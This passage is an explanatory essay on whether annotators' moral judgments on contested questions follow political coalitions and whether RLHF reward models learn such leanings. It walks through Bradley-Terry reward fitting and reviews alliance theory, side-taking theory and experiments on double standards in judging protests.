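# Do annotators' moral judgments follow group coalitions, and do reward models learn them?

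## How do annotators' judgments become a reward score?

A reward model gives a chatbot's answer a score that predicts how well people would judge it. Developers fit the reward model to the choices of annotators, people paid or recruited to judge model answers, and then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It took its standard form at OpenAI in 2022 with InstructGPT, a model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers and on judgments from other models, but human choices still matter. Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the leading laboratories guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

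Much of what annotators compare, such as summaries, stories and lists of ideas, has little to do with morality. But some prompts raise a contested moral question, meaning one on which large parts of a population hold opposed and lasting views. According to the coalition account, people's judgments on such questions largely serve their own side. If annotators judge this way and reward models learn this pattern, a chatbot trained on "human preferences" may in fact be trained on the judgments of whichever side supplied more annotators.

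Suppose a town's bus drivers go on strike and one of them keeps working. Is it wrong to cross the picket line? The striking drivers, their union and the party that the union backs form a coalition, which is a set of people or groups who support one another against rivals. The company, its owners and the opposing party form another. Each coalition has a group stake in the question, meaning what it gains or loses if most people come to accept one moral judgment. If most people in the town decide that crossing is wrong, fewer drivers will cross and the strike will grow stronger. These stakes give people on each side a reason to want one answer to prevail, but they don't determine whether crossing is wrong.

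### From a prompt to preference data

Suppose the driver who kept working asks a chatbot, "My co-workers are on strike. Is it wrong if I keep going to work?" This question is the prompt. The developer has a language model write two answers to it. According to answer A, working through the strike lets down colleagues who are giving up pay for something everyone will share. According to answer B, each worker is free to decide and owes the strikers nothing. An annotator reads both and picks the one they think is better. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer make one record of preference data.

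The strike prompt is invented, but some real prompts resemble it. For *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and gave them prompts that involve conflicting values. In one, a user asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In another, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt. Developers often break such rankings into pairs, so a ranking of four answers yields six comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons.

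In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) divides the simplest version of the pipeline into four steps: annotators rank answers, developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same answers, they fit a reward model to the result, and they train the language model against it. Often there is nothing to combine. Ouyang and colleagues had a single annotator judge most comparisons to save money. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier study that used the same method on summaries, also usually collected one label per comparison. When only one person has judged a pair, nobody can tell from the data whether others would have chosen differently.

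Where judgments overlapped, InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the figure for the summaries was 72%. Choosing the better of two summaries is hardly a moral question, yet people still disagreed on more than a quarter of the cases. A good deal of disagreement is therefore normal in this kind of work, and any effect of group coalitions has to be distinguished from it.

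### Fitting the score

A reward model usually starts out as a base model, an already trained language model. Engineers remove the last layer, which the model uses to choose the next word, and attach one that outputs a single number. Before training on preferences that number means nothing. To give it a meaning, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model. It turns the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two answers into the probability that a person prefers A:

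$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards one as A's score increases relative to the other. Lambert points out that only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same prediction as scores of 102 and 101, so a reward alone can't show whether an answer is good.

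Training then adjusts the model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. For each record, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

The loss on each judgment is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice. It is close to zero when the model confidently predicted that choice and large when it confidently predicted the opposite.

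Suppose 100 annotators see the two answers about the strike and 60 prefer A. Call the reward gap $d = r_A - r_B$ and the predicted probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. The average loss is $-0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.6$. The gap that gives this probability is

$$d = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

The average loss is 0.693 at a gap of zero and falls to 0.673 at a gap of 0.41. At 1.39 it rises to 0.778, because that gap implies only a 20% probability of choosing B, and 40 people chose it. The fitted gap is the logarithm of the odds of winning the comparison, so a gap of 1.39 would be right if 80 of the 100 people had chosen A, since $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$.

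The example is idealised, because nobody collects 100 votes on one pair. With a single vote, the loss would keep falling however large the gap grew. The gap stays limited because the same model has to fit all the other comparisons, which for InstructGPT came from about 33,000 prompts. The scores for the strike answers therefore depend partly on what other annotators preferred when they read about unions, unpaid overtime or loyalty to colleagues. This pooling makes reward models useful, since they have to score answers that no annotator has read. It could also spread a lean in the annotators' judgments to prompts that none of them saw.

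A gap of 0.41 doesn't show who chose which answer, or why. The gap would be the same if 60 trade unionists all chose A and 40 managers all chose B, if 100 people were all torn and would each pick A six times out of ten, or if 60 out of 100 people simply liked A's tone. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the single number discards whether the judgments behind it were contested. Some developers take a majority vote before fitting the reward model, which also discards the size of the split.

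The *CoVal* project tried to recover the reasons that rankings leave out. After ranking the answers, participants rated written criteria from −10 to +10 and could add their own. For the prompt about not hiring women, one criterion was that the answer should make a clear moral objection to discrimination, and another was that its tone should be neutral, neither scolding nor applauding the user. Both received positive average ratings. An ordinary ranking would have combined these two preferences into one order of four answers, without showing that they conflicted.

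### Training the language model

In the last step the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, since a model that chases the score without restraint tends to find odd answers that score well and read badly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the result that this training would reach if it worked perfectly:

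$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi^*$ is the same probability after training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers.

When annotators are divided, the size of $\beta$ strongly affects how often the model gives each answer. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the starting model gives each half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the reward gap of 0.41 produces a model that gives answer A 60% of the time, which matches the annotators. With $\beta = 5$, the odds become $1.5^5$, or about 7.6 to 1, and the share rises to 88%. At $\beta = 10$ it is 98%, so users would almost never see the answer that 40% of annotators preferred. Halpern and colleagues warn that a small difference in reward can move a large amount of probability when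 the model is pushed strongly toward higher reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model on the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers with one simple loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Any group pattern in the preference data can therefore reach the language model through DPO as well.

### Three links, and what a correlation can prove

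Coalition loyalties end up in a reward model only if three conditions are met, and any one of them can fail while the other two hold. People's moral judgments on contested questions must follow their coalition's position, annotators' ratings must do the same, and the reward model must preserve this pattern when it turns the ratings into scores.

Annotation is an unusual setting for moral judgment because it is a job. Annotators answer to a client with written instructions, rather than to friends and neighbours, as a voter arguing about the bus strike does. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors partly for how well their labels agreed with the researchers' own, wrote detailed guidelines for them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. These practices could reduce the group differences that opinion polls show, or leave them unchanged wherever the guidelines were vague.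 Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that time pressure and cultural context also influence annotators' choices, and that an annotator may favour a confident answer even when it is wrong.

A standard reward model also cannot learn that unionists prefer A and managers prefer B, because it receives a prompt and an answer but no information about the annotator. It can learn to favour whichever preference was more common in the data. If the 60 people who chose A were all unionists and the developer had hired 40 of them and 60 managers instead, the gap would change from +0.41 to −0.41. The reward model may also inherit leanings from its base model that are unrelated to the annotators.

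The link between annotators' sides and their judgments is the hardest to establish, and a correlation is not enough. Suppose the developer surveyed the annotators and found that nearly everyone who chose A came from a union household. Loyalty could explain this result, but so could at least four other things.

The unionists may care more about solidarity in general, and may have joined unions for that reason. This is the values account, on which people's moral values come first and lead them to a side. Experience may instead explain the split, if people from union households have lived through strikes and seen the harm done when a colleague goes in to work. The two groups may also hold different factual beliefs. For example, the unionists may believe that strikes usually win better pay, while the others expect the depot to close. Someone who changed their mind about that might change their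 verdict too, without changing their loyalty. Ouyang and colleagues allowed that their contractors' identity, beliefs, cultural background and personal history might affect value judgments, but they could not tell these influences apart.

The last rival explanation is that annotators interpret the wording of the instructions differently. If the instructions ask which answer is less "harmful", one annotator may think of harm to the strikers and another of harm to the driver who asked. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the same problem with "helpful", which can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. An annotator who sticks to one reading will look consistent, so asking the same question twice will not expose the problem. If groups read the word differently, their ratings will differ even where their moral views agree.

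Some annotators give answers without having a settled opinion on the question. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a set of harm ratings they examined, demographic and ideological traits explained little or nothing of who was inconsistent, so non-attitudes are more likely to blur a group difference than to create one. A weak correlation between group and judgment is therefore also ambiguous, because careless answers could be masking real group loyalties.

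Keeping the act the same and changing whom it helps gives better evidence. A researcher could ask the annotators who chose A about a strike by police officers whose union backs the rival party. Annotators who object to strike-breaking in general should condemn an officer who keeps working, as they condemned the driver, while some of those who were defending their side should excuse the officer. This test can still mislead, because a town is in more danger without police than without buses, and someone could judge the two strikes differently for that reason alone. Factual beliefs can also be partisan, since someone may expect a strike to do little damage because their own side called it.

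## Why would moral judgments follow group coalitions?

The fullest version of the coalition account is alliance theory, which Pinsof, Sears and Haselton presented in *Strange Bedfellows* (2023) to explain why certain political beliefs go together. They think these beliefs may have nothing in common except the groups they help, whereas a common answer in political psychology is that abstract values, such as equality or respect for authority, hold them together. Pinsof developed an earlier version of the theory and tested it on survey data in *Evolutionary Origins of Political Ideology* (2018).

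### Choosing allies and defending them

According to the theory, people look for allies who resemble them, who can help them reach their goals, and who share their friends and enemies. An ally who shares your enemies is less likely to desert you for one of them. Shared enemies can also unite groups with little else in common. Pinsof hypothesizes that wealthy businesspeople and lower-class white Americans ended up in the Republican Party together because both saw poor African Americans as rivals. He adds that the alliances could have turned out differently. For instance, many African Americans are Christians, and that shared religion might have brought different groups together.

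Allies then have to support each other in disputes, which among humans mostly means arguing. Pinsof describes three biases that help people do this. People play down the wrongs their allies commit, exaggerate the wrongs their allies suffer, and credit their allies' successes to talent or effort while blaming their failures on circumstances. Very weak ties can trigger these biases. In one experiment he reviews, participants learned that a stranger would be either their partner or their competitor in a trivia game. When the stranger scored high on a quiz, those expecting a partner were more likely to credit intelligence, and those expecting a competitor were more likely to think the quiz was easy.

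Two of his examples show how this could produce inconsistent principles. American conservatives are more likely than liberals to attribute poverty to a lack of effort. Yet Republicans are also more likely to say that immigrants take Americans' jobs, which attributes hardship to circumstances. That explanation suits the white working-class voters who have become important to the party. In the other example, a 2009 Pew Research Center survey, 34% of Democrats but only 14% of Republicans said that atheists face a lot of discrimination, while 23% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans said the same of evangelical Christians. If Democrats just cared more about discrimination, they should have been more likely to report it in both cases.

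A coalition of very different groups will need very different arguments, so its supporters' beliefs will not add up to one philosophy. Pinsof and colleagues write that, for the most part, no moral thread connects these beliefs, in a passage quoted by the blog Exploring the Problem Space. They think this is equally true of left and right, but they deny that it makes the two sides morally equal, because more harm follows when a coalition's enemies are vulnerable groups.

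Neither example shows that loyalty produces such beliefs, because both could have more ordinary explanations. Many evangelicals are Republicans, and some of them may have been reporting their own experience. A person can also believe, without contradiction, that laziness causes most poverty and that some people lose their jobs because of immigration.

### The test on election survey data

Pinsof used the 2016 American National Election Study, a national survey with 4,271 participants, to compare two explanations of people's views on eight policies. One was egalitarianism, a general attachment to equality, which he measured with four statements, including one that the country would be better off if people worried less about equality. The other was people's attitudes towards the groups and politicians involved. He measured these mostly with "feeling thermometers", on which respondents rate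 a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

For each policy, he calculated the variance explained, which is the share of the differences among people's answers that a set of measures accounts for. He also checked how much each explanation's effect shrank when he held the other constant.

| Policy | Variance explained by group attitudes | Variance explained by egalitarianism | Loss in effect of group attitudes, holding egalitarianism constant | Loss in effect of egalitarianism, holding group attitudes constant |
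|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | 50.3% | 18.0% | 5% | 85% |
| Government health insurance | 33.1% | 19.0% | 16% | 65% |
| Government aid to African Americans | 45.3% | 21.7% | 7% | 79% |
| Affirmative action | 25.7% | 10% | 5% | 90% |
| Gay marriage | 40.8% | 7.0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gay adoption | 30.4% | 3.8% | 0% | 80% |
| Higher tax on millionaires | 16.5% | 9.2% | 18% | 53% |
| Reducing income inequality | 23.6% | 17.4% | 27% | 50% |

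Group attitudes were a better predictor than egalitarianism for every policy, including the one explicitly about equality. Controlling for group attitudes removed 75% of the effect of egalitarianism on average, while controlling for egalitarianism removed only 10% of the effect of group attitudes.

Some of the measures overlap with the policy views they are meant to explain, so these numbers support the coalition account less strongly than they seem to. Warmth towards Barack Obama was one of the predictors of support for the Affordable Care Act, which people call Obamacare. For policies on race, Pinsof used a questionnaire that asks, among other things, whether black people should work their way up without special favours. He dropped that item when he analysed affirmative action but kept it for government aid, where respondents chose a point on a scale with "Blacks should help themselves"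 at one end.

A more basic problem is that the values account can produce the same pattern. Suppose egalitarianism makes people like the Democrats, with a correlation of 0.8, and liking the Democrats makes them support a policy, with a correlation of 0.6. If egalitarianism affects support in no other way, its correlation with support is $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. Liking the party therefore explains 36% of the variance in support ($0.6^2$), and egalitarianism explains 23% ($0.48^2$). Controlling for liking removes the effect of egalitarianism, while controlling for egalitarianism leaves the effect of liking unchanged, even though egalitarianism caused people to like the party in this example.

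Pinsof considers a model of this kind and rejects it, partly because Goren (2005), who followed the same people over time, found that changes in their party loyalty came before changes in their support for equality, and not the reverse. But Satherley and colleagues (2021) later found that egalitarianism came before party loyalty. In a note to *Strange Bedfellows*, Pinsof, Sears and Haselton reply that the questionnaire in that study, the Social Dominance Orientation scale, is a poor measure of abstract values because it picks up feelings about particular groups. That objection also applies to the 2018 test, whose four egalitarianism statements are identical to items from the same scale. If the scale doesn't measure an abstract value, the table doesn't show that abstract values lose to group loyalties.

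The survey also asked about policies. Someone's view on a tax rate differs from a judgment that a particular person acted wrongly, which is the kind of judgment annotators make when they rate answers about a strike.

### Judging acts so that bystanders agree

To explain why people make moral arguments instead of simply backing their friends, DeScioli and Kurzban (2013), in *A solution to the mysteries of morality*, start from the position of a bystander. Suppose two neighbours quarrel because one has taken the other's bicycle, and 20 other villagers have to decide whom to support. A bystander who picks a side will annoy somebody. The risk depends on what the other 19 do, because nobody wants to be on the weaker side or in a long fight between equal sides.

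The villagers could all support whichever neighbour has the higher status, a strategy DeScioli (2016) calls bandwagoning in *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment*. The quarrel would end quickly because everyone would be on the same side. But powerful people would learn that they can take what they like, which is bad for everyone with less power.

They could instead each support their own friend. This protects weaker people from bullies, but if each neighbour has ten friends, the village splits ten against ten. Evenly matched sides are the most likely to escalate, and DeScioli cites ethnographic reports of trivial squabbles that drew in hundreds of people this way.

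A third option is to pick a side based on what the two neighbours did, regardless of who they are. If everyone accepts a rule against stealing, all 20 will side against the thief, including the thief's ten friends, so there is no fight. If the thief is the one wronged next month, the same villagers will take the thief's side. The rule lets them agree each time without always favouring the same person.

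In side-taking theory, people use moral judgment instead of loyalty to choose sides in disputes, because loyalty works badly for this purpose. DeScioli says this is why people sometimes oppose their own friends and relatives on moral grounds, and why impartiality is a moral ideal. The theory therefore doesn't simply support the coalition account. In its simplest form, it predicts that an annotator from a union household would condemn a wrong by a union as readily as a wrong by a company.

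The theory also offers an explanation for why people condemn certain acts even when those acts have good results, which puzzles evolutionary psychologists. Most people think it wrong to push one person to their death to save five. This would be odd if morality existed to promote welfare. But bystanders who need a common signal may find it easier to agree on a rule about a type of act than on a calculation of consequences. DeScioli also cites an experiment in which participants said they were more willing to kill one brother to save five brothers than to kill one stranger to save five strangers. Closer ties made people readier to break the rule, which suggests that the reluctance to kill isn't just a crude form of kindness. The finding counts against some rival theories, but it doesn't show that moral judgment evolved to coordinate bystanders.

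Coalitions can still influence moral judgments through the choice of rules. The villagers could instead have coordinated on a rule against refusing to share. If the owner had three bicycles and the neighbour none, that rule would have made the owner the wrongdoer. Either rule ends the quarrel as long as everyone uses it, so each person has a reason to push for the rule that suits them. DeScioli reports experiments in which people do this. A contested moral question can be understood as one where people are still campaigning over which rule to use. In the bus strike, one camp wants "don't undercut your colleagues" and the other wants "everyone may decide for themselves". Members of each camp could apply their preferred rule impartially and still have chosen it because it helps their side.

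DeScioli adds that moral side-taking does not replace the other strategies. The benefit of judging impartially depends on what other people do. When everyone else backs their friends, a lone impartial judge loses a friend without preventing the fight. People may therefore choose sides by alliance in some areas of life and by moral rules in others. Alliance theory itself requires that people sometimes choose sides by moral rules. Pinsof argues that partisans phrase their demands in moral terms because third parties choose sides on moral grounds. That tactic could hardly work if every listener judged by loyalty alone.

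### Values and needs that come before the side

Moral foundations theory, the best-known version of the values account, holds that people have separate moral concerns about harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority, and purity. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) found that American liberals gave most weight to harm and fairness, while conservatives spread their concern more evenly over all five. The bundle of positions then has a common source, because a person who cares a great deal about authority and purity will find conservative positions convincing on many issues and will tend to join the conservative side for that reason.

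Pinsof objects that the questionnaires behind this finding mention groups that people already like or dislike. One item on authority is about whether a soldier should obey an order he disagrees with, and conservatives feel warmer towards the military. Conservatives might score differently if the item mentioned environmental regulators instead. He cites Frimer and colleagues (2014), who found that conservatives showed more respect than liberals for the authority of military and religious leaders, while liberals showed more respect for the authority of civil rights activists and environmentalists. The two groups did not differ on judges and office managers.

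This objection doesn't apply to all the evidence. Graham, Haidt and Nosek also asked people how much money they would want for breaking moral rules, for example by kicking a dog or cursing their parents to their face. Conservatives were less willing than liberals to break rules of loyalty, authority and purity for money, even though refusing to curse one's parents doesn't obviously benefit the Republican Party.

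The bus strike raises another difficulty for moral foundations theory. Crossing a picket line looks like disloyalty, so conservatives, who care more about loyalty, might be expected to condemn it more than liberals do. If union supporters on the left condemn it more, a defender of the theory could say that fairness matters more than loyalty here, or that people only owe loyalty to groups they regard as their own. The second answer moves the theory toward the coalition account.

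John Jost, a political psychologist, traces ideology to needs more basic than values. He argues that people differ in how strongly they need certainty, order and safety, and that these needs draw them towards some ideologies more than others. On this view, someone who finds uncertainty hard to bear will be attracted to ideas that defend existing arrangements and resist change. Jost, Glaser, Kruglanski and Sulloway (2003) combined 88 samples from 12 countries and found that such needs went together with conservatism. If temperament steers even some people towards a side, then part of the correlation between side and moral judgment existed before any loyalty formed.

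### What the commentators objected to

*Psychological Inquiry* published *Strange Bedfellows* and twelve commentaries on it. Brandt and Cassario's *Distinguishing between Worldview Conflict and Shared Alliances* was the one that tested the theory on data. They defend the worldview conflict hypothesis, which says that people dislike groups whose attitudes and values they think conflict with their own. They object that alliance theory takes much of its evidence from research on this hypothesis, although the same results would appear if conflicting values caused the dislike. For example, liberals and conservatives dislike each other's groups about equally. That could be because the groups are political rivals, or because group membership is a good indication of what someone believes.

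To distinguish between the explanations, Brandt and Cassario looked for groups whose perceived beliefs don't match how their members vote. For example, people see American Muslims as fairly conservative, but most American Muslims vote Democratic. For 16 groups in the 2016 election study, they measured how much hostility towards the group depended on a respondent's party. They then tried to predict this figure from the group's perceived ideology, as a measure of worldview, and the share of its members who voted for Donald Trump, as a measure of alliance.

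Both predicted very well, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.81, but their errors differed. Perceived ideology wrongly implied that Republicans would be relatively friendly to Muslims, while votes predicted Republicans' attitude correctly. Votes predicted poorly for feminists and rich people, and ideology did better. Each predictor still contributed when the researchers used both together. The test is small, with only 16 groups, and Brandt and Cassario acknowledge that respondents might infer a group's votes from its beliefs or its beliefs from its votes. They also measured hostility rather than moral judgments about acts. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that values are only excuses for alliances.

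Hostility may depend on more than these two predictors. *Who goes with whom*, a set of five studies on how Americans picture political coalitions, reports that partisans' hostility towards a group also depends on whether they think the group is concerned with widespread, tangible welfare or with narrow "special" interests. This held after controlling for how extreme the group seemed in ideology and party.

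Pliskin (2023), in *The Full Equation*, disputes the inference from inconsistent judgments to alliances. She reports that only 32% of Americans who identify as Republican generally think a pregnant woman should be allowed an abortion in the first three months. The figure rises to 76% if the woman was raped, to 86% if her health is at serious risk, and to 59% if the health of the fetus is. Pliskin argues that psychologists have known about this kind of variation for decades and never took it as proof that people lack moral values. The circumstances affect which values people apply and how much weight they give each one.

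As with the strike by police officers, the cases differ morally. Someone who values both the fetus and the woman has good reason to answer differently after a rape or in a medical emergency. The woman's political side is the same in all four cases, so the variation in answers isn't evidence of group loyalty.

Pliskin also objects that people often choose allies because they share beliefs with them, so some of the similarity that alliance theory treats as a cause of alliances may consist of moral convictions. Her other objection is that the theory's evidence comes from the United States, where two parties force very different groups together and polarisation is high. She expects alliances to have less influence in systems with many parties, where voters can find one closer to their own views. She prefers a model in which moral values and alliance motives both affect judgment, in proportions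 that depend on the situation.

The title of another commentary, *The Dangers of Alliances Caused the Evolution of Moral Principles* (2023), is close to the argument of side-taking theory. Pinsof and colleagues answered their critics in *The Strange Epicycles of Political Psychology*. Epicycles were the extra circles that astronomers added to an Earth-centred model of the heavens to make it fit the observations, so the title seems to mean that the rival theories have been patched up in the same way.

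### Observations that would separate the accounts

The most direct test compares striking bus drivers with striking police officers. Side-taking theory and the values account both predict that, wherever people share a rule, their verdict in this comparison will mostly not depend on whom the act helps. Experimenters have run many tests of this kind, including one on insurance prices that Pinsof cites.

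It would help to add a case in which annotators have no side, such as a bus strike in a country whose parties and unions they know nothing about. If annotators from union households still condemn the driver who works while others excuse him, their general values or their experience of strikes would be the likelier explanation. If the difference disappears, that would support the coalition account. Pinsof cites a similar comparison from Norton and Ariely's (2011) survey of 5,522 Americans. Democratic and Republican voters preferred equality to the same degree when choosing between hypothetical societies with different distributions of wealth, but Democrats wanted more equality than Republicans when asked about the ideal distribution for the United States. The money experiment by Graham, Haidt and Nosek is evidence against the coalition account, since partisans differed even though no rival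 group was mentioned. Perhaps values divide people more on purity and authority than on equality.

Another approach is to give people the fact they disagree about. In studies that Pinsof reviews, liberals and conservatives differed in their compassion for people on welfare, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once researchers described a particular recipient as either hard-working and unlucky or unwilling to work. Pinsof rightly counts this as evidence against the idea that liberals are more compassionate by nature. The result also fits equally well with two groups that share the principle of helping those who can't help themselves but hold different beliefs about who the poor are. These studies don't show whether loyalty gave them those beliefs.

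The accounts also disagree about who should be least consistent. Pinsof predicts that extreme partisans will apply double standards more often than moderates, even though the most engaged partisans most often say that morality motivates them. Pliskin expects alliances to influence beliefs less when people hold those beliefs with real moral conviction. A researcher could ask annotators how strongly they feel about an issue and how attached they are to a party, then test which predicts whether they change their verdict when the beneficiary changes.

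Testing her prediction about party systems would require annotators from many countries. The *CoVal* project had only about 50 participants per country. With 25 people on each side of a national dispute, the two groups would have to differ by nearly 30 percentage points for the gap to be distinguishable from chance.

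## Do people judge the same act differently depending on which side it helps?

Valdesolo and DeSteno (2007) tested whether people excuse selfishness by members of their own group, even when the group is new and nearly meaningless. As Northeastern University described the experiment, participants had to divide two tasks, one easy and enjoyable and the other difficult and tedious, between themselves and a stranger. They could assign the tasks randomly, which guaranteed fairness, or as they liked. Other participants watched someone take the easy task and rated how fair that was. These observers forgave members of their own group as readily as people forgave themselves, and judged members of the other group more harshly.

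That experiment had only 76 participants. In *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”*, Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024) repeated it online with 610 Americans, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, participants estimated how many dots appeared on a screen, and the researchers then labelled them "overestimators" or "underestimators" at random. Psychologists call such made-up groups minimal groups. After an online chat, participants learned that they or someone else would decide who got an eight-minute picture puzzle and who got 20 minutes of hard logic problems. The original result did not replicate. Participants generally thought that members of the other group had assigned the tasks as fairly as members of their own group had. Only people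 who identified strongly with their new group favoured it.

In a second experiment, Robertson and colleagues replaced the made-up groups with real parties and recruited 606 people, half Democrats and half Republicans. This time participants rated the choices of political opponents as less fair than those of fellow partisans. The strength of participants' party ties made no significant difference.

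Assigning someone a dull puzzle has nothing to do with politics, so these participants weren't defending their party's policies or principles. The experiment is therefore good evidence that party membership alone can affect a moral judgment. It is weaker evidence about how a group's stake in the outcome affects judgment, because neither party gained anything from the choice. Participants may also have judged people from their own party less harshly just because they liked them better. In *Humanizing the Transgressor and Lightening the Immoral Behavior*, people judged the same misconduct less severe when the researchers had given the wrongdoer a likeable personality.

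### Protests for and against a cause

In a 2017 YouGov poll, 66% of Black Americans and 29% of White Americans said it was appropriate for Black athletes to kneel during the national anthem in protest at racist police violence. The gap between the parties was larger, with 59% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans saying it was appropriate. In *Double Standards in Judging Collective Action*, Reimer, Branković and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered experiments with 2,776 people to test for two possible double standards, one based on who the protesters are and one based on what they want.

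The researchers first asked 60 people to suggest actions that a group might take, added others from the research literature, and had another 143 people rate the resulting 72. Everyone accepted petitions and almost nobody accepted bomb threats, so neither would have revealed much about whether judgments depend on who is protesting. The researchers kept 25 actions, ranging from public speeches to blocking roads and insulting opponents. In the main experiments, each participant read about one group of protesters and said whether each action was an acceptable way for that group to protest.

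Counting the yes answers would treat a speech and a roadblock as equal. Reimer and colleagues instead used an item response model, which estimates how tolerant each person is and how acceptable each action is at the same time:

$$P(\text{person } j \text{ accepts action } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(\theta_j+\beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is how accepting person $j$ is of protest actions, $\beta_i$ is how acceptable action $i$ is, and $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the action separates tolerant people from intolerant ones. The curve has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry model. For an action with $\alpha_i = 1$ and $\beta_i = 0$, a person of average tolerance ($\theta_j = 0$) has a 50% chance of accepting it, and a person with $\theta_j = 0.9$ has a 71% chance. The researchers expressed $\theta$ in standard deviations, so a double standard appears as a difference in average tolerance between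 people who judged different groups of protesters.

In the first experiment, which resembles the bus strike, 443 British people with working-class or professional jobs read about a bill that would make it easier to fire workers in one of those two kinds of job. The bill outraged them more when it threatened their own class. Yet they were no more accepting of protests by their own class (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.20 to 0.20). Both classes were slightly more tolerant, by 0.20 standard deviations, when the protesters had working-class jobs.

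In the second experiment, in January 2021, 800 Black and 800 White Americans judged protests for or against "defunding the police", which meant moving money from police departments to services such as housing and education. Participants did not favour protesters of their own race (0.01), and even those who identified strongly with their race barely did (0.05). The cause made more difference, but only among participants who rejected "system-justifying" beliefs, such as the belief that society is generally fair. They were more accepting of the same actions when the protesters wanted to defund the police. Participants who held such beliefs found protests on both sides about equally unacceptable. The sample was 63% liberal and 16% conservative, so it may have contained too few committed conservatives to reveal a double standard among them.

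One result from this experiment does not fit the coalition account well. Participants who supported the protesters' position on police funding were not reliably more tolerant than those who opposed it. The estimated difference was 0.14, but the interval ran from −0.12 to 0.40, which allows for a fair-sized effect.

In the third experiment, a balanced sample of 733 liberals and conservatives judged protests for or against restricting abortion in June 2022, just before the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Liberals were 0.90 standard deviations more tolerant when the protesters opposed restrictions, while conservatives were 0.24 standard deviations more tolerant when the protesters supported restrictions. If tolerance is normally distributed, the typical liberal judging allies was more tolerant than about 82% of liberals judging opponents, compared with about 59% for conservatives.

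Gender mattered much less than ideology. Women were slightly more accepting of protests against restrictions (0.14, with an interval reaching zero), but liberal and conservative women leaned in opposite directions. On average, men and women in the sample supported restrictions equally, so gender was a poor predictor of a participant's side.

Reimer and colleagues write that progressives showed a double standard in all three experiments. The first can't establish this, because all of its protesters were defending workers' rights. Left-wing participants accepted more of their actions, but they might have been just as tolerant of a conservative protest. The evidence for a double standard among progressives therefore comes from the second and third experiments, and the evidence for one among conservatives comes only from the third. In both experiments, each participant judged only one group of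 protesters, so the results describe averages and can't show how many people would apply a double standard if they judged both groups.

### Party loyalty or political belief?

Loyalty to a political camp could partly explain these double standards, but Reimer and colleagues point out that loyalty alone would make both camps equally biased, which isn't what they found. They suggest that conservatives may dislike disruption because it threatens social order, even when they agree with the protesters, while progressives may welcome a challenge to the system. Another possibility is that people judge a protest as a means to an end, and accept more extreme means when they see the end as a matter of right and wrong. If so, a liberal who accepts a sit-in for abortion rights but rejects one against them is applying a single principle, that the end can justify the means.

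To separate loyalty to a camp from belief in its cause, an experimenter would need people from one camp to protest for the other camp's cause, such as Republicans marching to defund the police. Real movements rarely provide such cases. Someone who reads about a protest against abortion restrictions will infer from the cause that most of the protesters are liberals. The liberal in the sit-in example meets the report's definition of a double standard whether the motive is loyalty or belief, but only loyalty would support the coalition account.

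The absence of class and race effects is weaker evidence against that account than it seems. In alliance theory, a person's side consists of their allies, who may belong to other races or classes. For example, a White liberal may regard Black protesters as allies and White opponents of police reform as rivals. Consistent with this, participants who rejected system-justifying beliefs were somewhat more tolerant of Black protesters, whatever their own race. The experiments are evidence against the simpler idea that people's judgments favour the demographic group they were born into.

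### Violence by opponents and against them

People agree more about assault than about sit-ins, so party might matter less when they judge assault. *When Push Comes to Shove* (Phillips, Munis and colleagues, 2025) compared how much people's judgments depend on the act and on who committed it. Participants read about people arrested after a protest turned violent. The researchers varied the act, from graffiti to severe injury with a weapon, along with the person's party, race, age, job and other details.

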